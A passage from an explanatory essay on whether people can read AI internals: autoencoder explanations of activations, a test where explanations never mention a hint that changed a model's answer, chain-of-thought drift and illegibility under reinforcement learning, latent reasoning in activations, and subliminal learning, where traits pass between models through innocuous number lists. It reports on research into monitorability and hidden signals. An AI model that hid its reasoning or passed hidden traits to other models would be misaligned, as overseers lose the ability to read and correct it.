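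### Why reconstruction can't certify meaning

A human reader would at least notice that something was wrong in the "lamp lamp zebra" example. Denamganaï proves that a system can also produce fluent, sensible English that misstates what the activations mean, and still get exactly the same reconstruction score as a system that describes them accurately.

Suppose that the verbalizer and reconstructor work well, and that "Russian" in an explanation really does go with activations about Russian. Now exchange "Russian" and "French" in everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the exchange before doing anything else:

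| | Original pair | Altered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | h | h |
| Explanation | "The user's first language is Russian" | "The user's first language is French" |
| Text after the reconstructor's first step | "The user's first language is Russian" | "The user's first language is Russian" |
| Rebuilt activation | R(V(h)) | R(V(h)) |

For every activation, the two rebuilt versions are identical, and so is the error. Someone using the altered pair to investigate the language fault would start looking for French training data.

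The proof covers any reversible rewriting of the explanations. Call the rewriting σ and its reverse σ⁻¹. The altered verbalizer produces σ(V(h)), and the altered reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before R, so the round trip gives

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Any score that depends only on the round trip must therefore be the same for both pairs, even though a reader learns different things from them. Taking the altered text at face value is like reading the original text with a faulty dictionary. Depending on σ, the reader may get everything right, get the languages wrong, or learn nothing, as would happen if σ scrambled whole texts at random. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the explanations correctly.

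The verbalizer and reconstructor form a signalling game. As with Paul Revere's lanterns, success depends only on the sender and receiver agreeing on what the signals mean. The human reader has no part in that agreement.

The proof doesn't show that trained systems make such exchanges, and Denamganaï accepts that the two kinds of success might go together in practice. The warm start gives a reason to expect that they do. Once a verbalizer has learned to write "Russian" for Russian, starting to make an exchange would cause reconstruction errors until the reconstructor adapted to it. The penalty for changing the verbalizer's way of writing would also discourage the exchange.

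Only some checks can detect an exchange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and shuffling their parts, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This counts against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But the altered pair would pass the same test, because a paraphrase of "the user's first language is French" still contains the word "French". The rhyme experiment is a better check. If the system had exchanged "rabbit" and "mouse", the researchers would have found "mouse" in the explanation, changed it to "rabbit", and watched the model rhyme with "mouse". The experiment connects the text to behaviour that people already understand, which the reconstruction score does not. But it tests only the words that somebody thinks to edit.

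### Right conversation, wrong details

Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from real explanations, using the autoencoders already released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, covering things like the topic or the user's request. It then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight near misses. In one, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.

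Readers faced two tests. In the first, they had to pick the true account from among accounts of other conversations. In the second, they had to pick it from among its own near misses. The score is the share of false accounts that a reader ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Editing can leave traces that give the true account away, so Denamganaï also ran every reader with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain measures how much of the remaining distance the right evidence covers:

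gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 against near misses, with a floor of 0.563. Its gain was therefore 0.052 / 0.437, or about 12%. These are the main results for Qwen:

| Reader and evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against near misses | Gain against near misses | Gain after rewording the true account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
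| Language model with the transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model with the explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor with the explanation | 0.786 | 0.526 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe with the activation | 0.857 | 0.658 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations were good enough to find the right conversation but not to get its details right. An explanation about a fantasy adventure rules out accounts of recipes and tax forms, but it doesn't help to choose between two kinds of adventure. In the last column, where Denamganaï rephrased the true account, the gains for the reconstructor and the probe became too small to distinguish from zero, so their earlier gains had come mostly from the account's wording. The language model's gain remained, and was about twice as large for Gemma, at 25% to 26% of what the transcript provides.

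Denamganaï attributes this to the verbalizer's training, which compares each rebuilt activation with a single target. An explanation therefore scores no higher for ruling out a similar but false account.

That may be right, but the results don't isolate this cause. The probe read the activation directly and did little better, so some of the details may not have been in the activation in an easily readable form. Each activation also came from a single point near the end of a conversation, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing explanations from several points. The near-perfect score with the transcript is partly a result of how the test was made, because another model had used the transcript to remove unsuitable near misses. Still, the missing details were not obscure, since a much smaller program that only judges whether one sentence follows from another gained 63% from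 the transcript and nothing reliable from the explanations.

Denamganaï tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed private conventions, such as swapping "Russian" and "French". If they had, a reconstructor from a different system should do worse with the explanations. For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did just as well against near misses as Qwen's own. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, but the advantage reversed after rewording, which Denamganaï couldn't explain. So Gemma's pair may share some conventions that Qwen's reconstructor misses. Such conventions can't be the main problem, because both models' explanations failed to separate true accounts from near misses.

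### Did a hint change the answer?

All of these accounts concerned facts a reader could establish from the transcript, so by Denamganaï's inequality an explanation can add nothing. A second experiment concerned something that depends on the model. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts included a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was D.

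Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint but D when the professor recommends D, so the hint has changed its answer. If the professor recommends B instead, Qwen answers B, as it would have done anyway. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the letter it recommended, so the only way to tell them apart from outside is to run the question again without the hint.

Given one case where the hint had mattered and one where it hadn't, a probe trained to tell them apart from the activations was right 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma on a standard set of general-knowledge questions. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No reader using the explanations gained more than 8%.

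An activation oracle for Gemma didn't help either. This is a weak test of oracles, because Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text." and used a layer it hadn't been trained on. In the earlier experiment, a language model reading the oracle's answers had gained 19% against near misses, a little less than with the autoencoder's explanations.

This is stronger evidence than the near-miss experiment that explanations leave out things an overseer would want to know, because the probe shows that the activations contained the information. However, the test covers only one position in the prompt, so an explanation from another position might have mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, in which a black square marked the right answer in thirty questions and then marked a wrong one. Their scores stopped improving early in training, and they suggest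 that activations may contain little about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the models and hints were different.

The training objective is another possible explanation. If a fact accounts for 1% of the variation among activations, describing it can raise the variance explained by only about 0.01, however important the fact is to a safety researcher. Because the verbalizer has a limited number of words, it scores better by describing the topic. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this when they followed their autoencoders through 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written.

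### Rewarding true claims

Researchers can try rewarding truth separately if reconstruction doesn't reward it. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the text and with several ways the model might have continued it. They raised the verbalizer's reward for specific claims that proved correct and lowered it for false ones.

Using the judge throughout training made false claims rarer, mainly because the explanations became vague. One passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge referred to a "likely university setting". Adding the judge only for a final 50 rounds made the explanations substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness, although they were less likely to reveal a concept that the researchers had inserted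 into the activations.

The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so its instructions said that claims about the model's inner state should "earn nothing and cost nothing". The extra training therefore directly rewards the verbalizer for being right about the gift cards, but not about whether the model believes it is being tested.

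## What happens when an AI writes in a notation of its own?

Activations need translating because people have never communicated in them. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, is much easier to read. The model learned to write by predicting huge amounts of human text, so it normally uses words like "add" and "therefore" as people do, without having had to agree on their meanings with its readers.

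Later training can weaken this convention. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, often by its final answer alone, and training makes everything in the successful attempts slightly more likely.

Suppose a model working on a puzzle about directions exchanged "north" and "south" throughout its chain of thought, and also read its own notes that way. If P(z) is the probability that it writes a particular chain of thought z, its chance of being right is

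P(z₁) × P(right after z₁) + P(z₂) × P(right after z₂) + …

The exchange changes the wording of each z but neither of its two probabilities, so the model's reward stays exactly the same. Denamganaï's altered autoencoder kept its reconstruction score in the same way. Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor the exchange, and a model that had made it in writing but not yet in reading would misread its own text.

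Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a more general version. They measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write and what the model writes. Training that rewards only the answer sets no upper limit on this divergence, but training a model to copy worked solutions does, because the solutions stay the same however long the training lasts.

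They also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. If people get a sum wrong 10% of the time, a model that gets it wrong once in a thousand attempts has drifted by about 0.5 bits, and one that gets it wrong once in a million by about 1.5 bits, even if both write flawless English. Sullivan and Koller reply that when people can't solve a problem, a model that reaches the right answer through the text people would write must be giving that text a new meaning. But the model could instead reach the answer by writing a better argument in ordinary words.

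Their experiments say more about what happens in practice. They trained three small models on school maths problems, five times by reward and five times by copying worked solutions. Other language models then saw part of a chain of thought, without the question, and had to guess which answer it was leading to:

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training by reward | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to the other runs |
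|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns compare reward with copying, and a negative number means readers followed the rewarded text less well. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its text stayed legible. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Their separate runs also became harder for one another to follow, so each run apparently drifted in its own direction, much as players of a signalling game can settle on different conventions by chance.

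This is reasonable evidence that learning new skills by reward can make text harder to follow, but it comes from three small models and one set of problems. The test may also count a change of style as drift. For example, a model that leaves its arithmetic to the last line will score badly on partial text even if every word has its usual meaning.

### How odd has the text become?

Some of the oddness is only jargon. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, a tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Most programmers could have worked that out themselves. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a line from an OpenAI model's reasoning that is harder to interpret: "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

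*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers track such changes by publishing a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the score, after researchers had checked its scores against people's. The score would measure only whether a person can follow the text, not whether the reasoning is correct or reflects what the model did. Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way, and describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative". Anthropic and OpenAI use other measures, so the three companies' results are hard to compare. In one recent report, OpenAI printed what it called "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

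Measuring legibility can go wrong for a mundane reason. In 2025 Arun Jose published a study in which a language model graded the reasoning of several other models for illegibility. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, got an average score of 4.3, where higher is worse, and some of its text was complete gibberish. R1's weights are public, so various companies run copies of it. The blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different company's copy and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

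| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Responses scoring 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's study) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (the rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% |

The second copy wrote more clearly and also did better on the questions, so R1's gibberish probably came from a fault in how the first company ran the model rather than from a private language. Jose accepted this and said the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions.

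Models also mix languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made R1 easier to read but slightly worse at its tasks. It isn't clear that the mixing was useful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes its effect on performance as debated. Bilingual people also switch languages, and a reader who knows both languages can follow them.

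### Shorthand, noise or padding?

Odd text might be a shorthand in which familiar words have acquired new meanings that help the model. It might also be noise left over from training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that did nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important match. Or the text might be padding, which helps because of its length rather than its content. A model passes its input through all its layers again for every word it writes, so a longer text gives it more computation. 1a3orn also suggests that filler might help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

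These explanations predict different results if a researcher edits the text:

| Explanation | Delete the odd words | Replace them with other filler |
|---|---|---|
| Working shorthand | The model does much worse | The model does much worse |
| Leftover noise | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Padding | The model does worse | Little or no change |

Jose found that models did considerably worse when they had to answer without the illegible parts of their reasoning, which suggests that those parts are not pure noise. But Jose points out that a model may also do worse because the edited text is unlike anything it saw in training. Across 100 questions with 100 attempts each, Jose found very little overall relation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

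Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several studies showing that padding can work in place of reasoning. Researchers at New York University got a model to solve problems using strings of dots instead of readable steps, though they had to train it specially to do so. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning and found that performance on a formal task did not drop. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' reasoning had very little effect on the answer.

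Most of those steps were in good English. So a reader can't assume that legible text shows how the model reached its answer, or that illegible text is hiding something. Newer models may behave differently, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that some well-known criticisms of AI reasoning apply only to models that are now obsolete.

The case for noise comes mostly from how training works, with some support from practice. According to a Meta report mentioned by one of 1a3orn's commenters, gibberish usually lowers a model's reward, but it can become more common later in training when "some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced".

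The idea that models invent a new shorthand has the least support. 1a3orn doubts that a model would need one, because English already has words for fine distinctions, such as "robust" and "reasonable" for plans, and because reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen habits a model already has. Some words have shifted slightly in meaning. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, used "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning, but most readers could guess that from the context. Deleting a more obscure word could show only that it matters. To show that it has a meaning, a researcher would have to propose a translation, put the word into new problems, and check that the model responds as it should if the translation is right.

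### Reasoning without words

Recent models can also solve more problems without any visible reasoning. Researchers have gone further and built models that reason in activations by design.

Shibo Hao and colleagues described one of these, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary language model turns its last activation into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one word, and takes that word's embedding as its next input. Coconut takes the activation itself as its next input while it reasons, then gives its answer in words. Hao's team first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the first step of each solution with activations, then the first two steps, and so on.

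On a logic test that required a lot of planning, Coconut was right 97% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words. It did worse on school maths, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%.

The researchers could see some of Coconut's reasoning by checking which words an activation would have produced. In one problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The most likely words after the first activation included "180" and "9", the results of two different first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. A written solution would normally have started with only one. The activation seems to have kept both as options, which may be why Coconut did well at planning.

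An activation can hold far more information than a written word. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 words and parts of words, so each one it writes can carry at most log₂(50,257) ≈ 15.6 bits. An activation in its smallest version has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. The model certainly doesn't use all of that capacity, but nothing forces it to put its intermediate results into units that people already have names for. Without written words, a reader would have to rely on probes, interventions and models that put activations into words, all of which have limitations.

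No developer has confirmed using such a design in a leading model, according to Davies and Bearman. Press reports have described a related design in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which still writes a chain of thought.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a signal that one model could pick up and another mostly couldn't, although both received exactly the same text. They called the effect subliminal learning. The experiment goes like this:

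1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random-looking numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. Throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a second model, the student, on what is left.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

When teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The trait mostly failed to transfer when the two came from different base models.

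Cloud told Scientific American, in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the teacher model that wrote the numbers can't tell owl lists from other lists "better than chance". The student acquires the preference for owls only when training on the numbers changes its weights.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A toy network with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the idea. Its tendency to write certain numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.4 and b to 0.2, which also changes its numbers:

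| Network | a | b | Tendency to write certain numbers | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Student with the same wiring | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Student whose liking for owls is a − b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both students learn only to match the teacher's numbers, which they do by raising a and b equally. The first also picks up most of the teacher's liking for owls. The second matches the numbers just as well but picks up none of it, because its weights function differently. According to the theorem, a small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, never moves a student like the first away from the teacher.

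Cloud's group also tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the network as having ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs that stand for nothing. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on artificial images, without ever seeing a digit or a label. After this training, Cloud's student could recognise more than half of real handwritten digits.

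*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trait can pass from one language model to another through numbers. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its activations. The shift makes the model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way peculiar to that model. A student model trained on those numbers can imitate them by learning the same shift, which makes it talk about cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but left its instruction in place, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift the student had learned removed more than half of the effect. They also found that the shifts for various traits in OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. Both models may have something that works like a liking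 for cats, but it affects their numbers differently.

Two models don't have to be identical for this to work, though it helps a great deal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared versions of a small model called Pythia that differed in their starting weights or in the order in which they had read their training text. They counted a run as a success if the student ended up liking the animal more than every one of the comparison students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher:

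| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Typical gain in a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, contrary to what *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued, but the typical effect nearly vanishes without one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The share of the signal that lies in plain frequencies, which a codebreaker would check first, therefore depends on the model.

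The effect also depends on the student's instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. During training, the student's instructions began "You are ChatGPT". When asked about animals under the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies. The figure fell to 13% with no instructions and 0.9% under "You are Qwen". They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect does seem fragile, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA.

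Models can pass on more than preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on number sequences learned to reply in French after a female name, although the sequences contained no names or French.

The best way for an outsider to read such a signal may be to examine how the student model's weights changed, instead of the numbers it was trained on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying what a student learned by comparing those changes with directions that represent words in the original model. Someone who had only the lists of numbers would lack the most important context, the network that the numbers act on.

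### Concepts that have no word

A machine may also have a useful concept that no human language has a word for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

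The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining direction well.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move in some of these positions. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after studying. The smallest improvement was from 38% to 44%, and the largest was from 0% to 42%.

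Each player had only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may partly have learned to expect its general style. Even so, the results suggest that people can learn a machine's concept from worked examples, as Hofstadter's finder could learn a rule from rows of dots. The players and AlphaZero already shared the board, the rules and the aim of the game, which helped.

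The grandmasters learned from moves rather than definitions, which makes it hard to discuss what they learned. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, proposed a remedy with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people and models should share newly coined words, some for machine concepts that people lack and some for human concepts that models grasp poorly. Existing words can mislead, because a person who sees a machine's concept labeled "sharp" or "safe" will assume that it matches the human one.

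To give a model a new word, the researchers add one entry to its vocabulary and adjust only that word's embedding, using examples of how the model should respond when a request contains the word. In their first tests, they made one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes a model's answers more varied.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up later that year, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in English. One model said that a word trained on incorrect answers meant a lack of complete or coherent answers. The researchers then replaced the word with its explanation and checked whether the model behaved the same way. This is a good test of whether an explanation works on the model, but a person may still not understand it. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms,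 words that produced the right behaviour although people could see no connection.

So far, researchers have mainly used the method to teach a model words for concepts that people already understood, such as length and flattery. To coin a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts, somebody would first have to identify the concept, which brings back the difficulty of dividing activations into meaningful units.

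### Messages that change how to read the next one

Every method described so far assumes that a signal's meaning stays the same while the decoder works on it. Ventris could combine evidence from hundreds of tablets because a sign stood for the same syllable on all of them. In *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common* (University of Oxford, 2026), a doctoral student describes self-modifying communication, where meanings don't stay fixed because messages change the rules for interpreting later ones.

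Suppose the signals 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean north, east, south and west, and that sending any signal twice in a row shifts all the meanings one place clockwise. In the message 1, 3, 3, 1, the first 1 means north, but the last 1 means east because the 3 was repeated. An outsider who recorded where people went after each 1 would eventually see all four directions about equally often, and might decide that the signal meant nothing.

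That example could still be decoded, because the rule for changing the rules never changes. The system is an ordinary code with a memory, and a decoder who considers this possibility can look for what the memory contains. Germany's Enigma machines changed their substitution alphabet with every letter, but Allied codebreakers read the messages once they knew the wiring and could guess some of the words.

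The Oxford example is harder to decode because much of the content is never in the signal. When a sender repeats a word, as in "I like like", the receiver predicts the rest of the message from a model that the two maintain together. Both then update the model, so the next repetition may call for a different completion. An outsider would need the current state of the model, which depends on everything the pair have exchanged before.

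Self-modifying communication is formally possible, but nobody has observed it in an existing AI system. The student says the research isn't evidence that current AI systems use it, or a prediction that extraterrestrials do. The idea might become relevant to AI systems with long memories if they gradually changed how the people or programs they deal with interpret their output.

There are also reasons to think such systems would be rare. If the receiver in the directions example misses one of the 3s, they will read the next signal as north instead of east and stay one place off from then on. With an ordinary code, they would lose only the missed signal. The student adds that artificial agents in simulations tend to settle on stable conventions, so reliable communication may generally require fixed rules.
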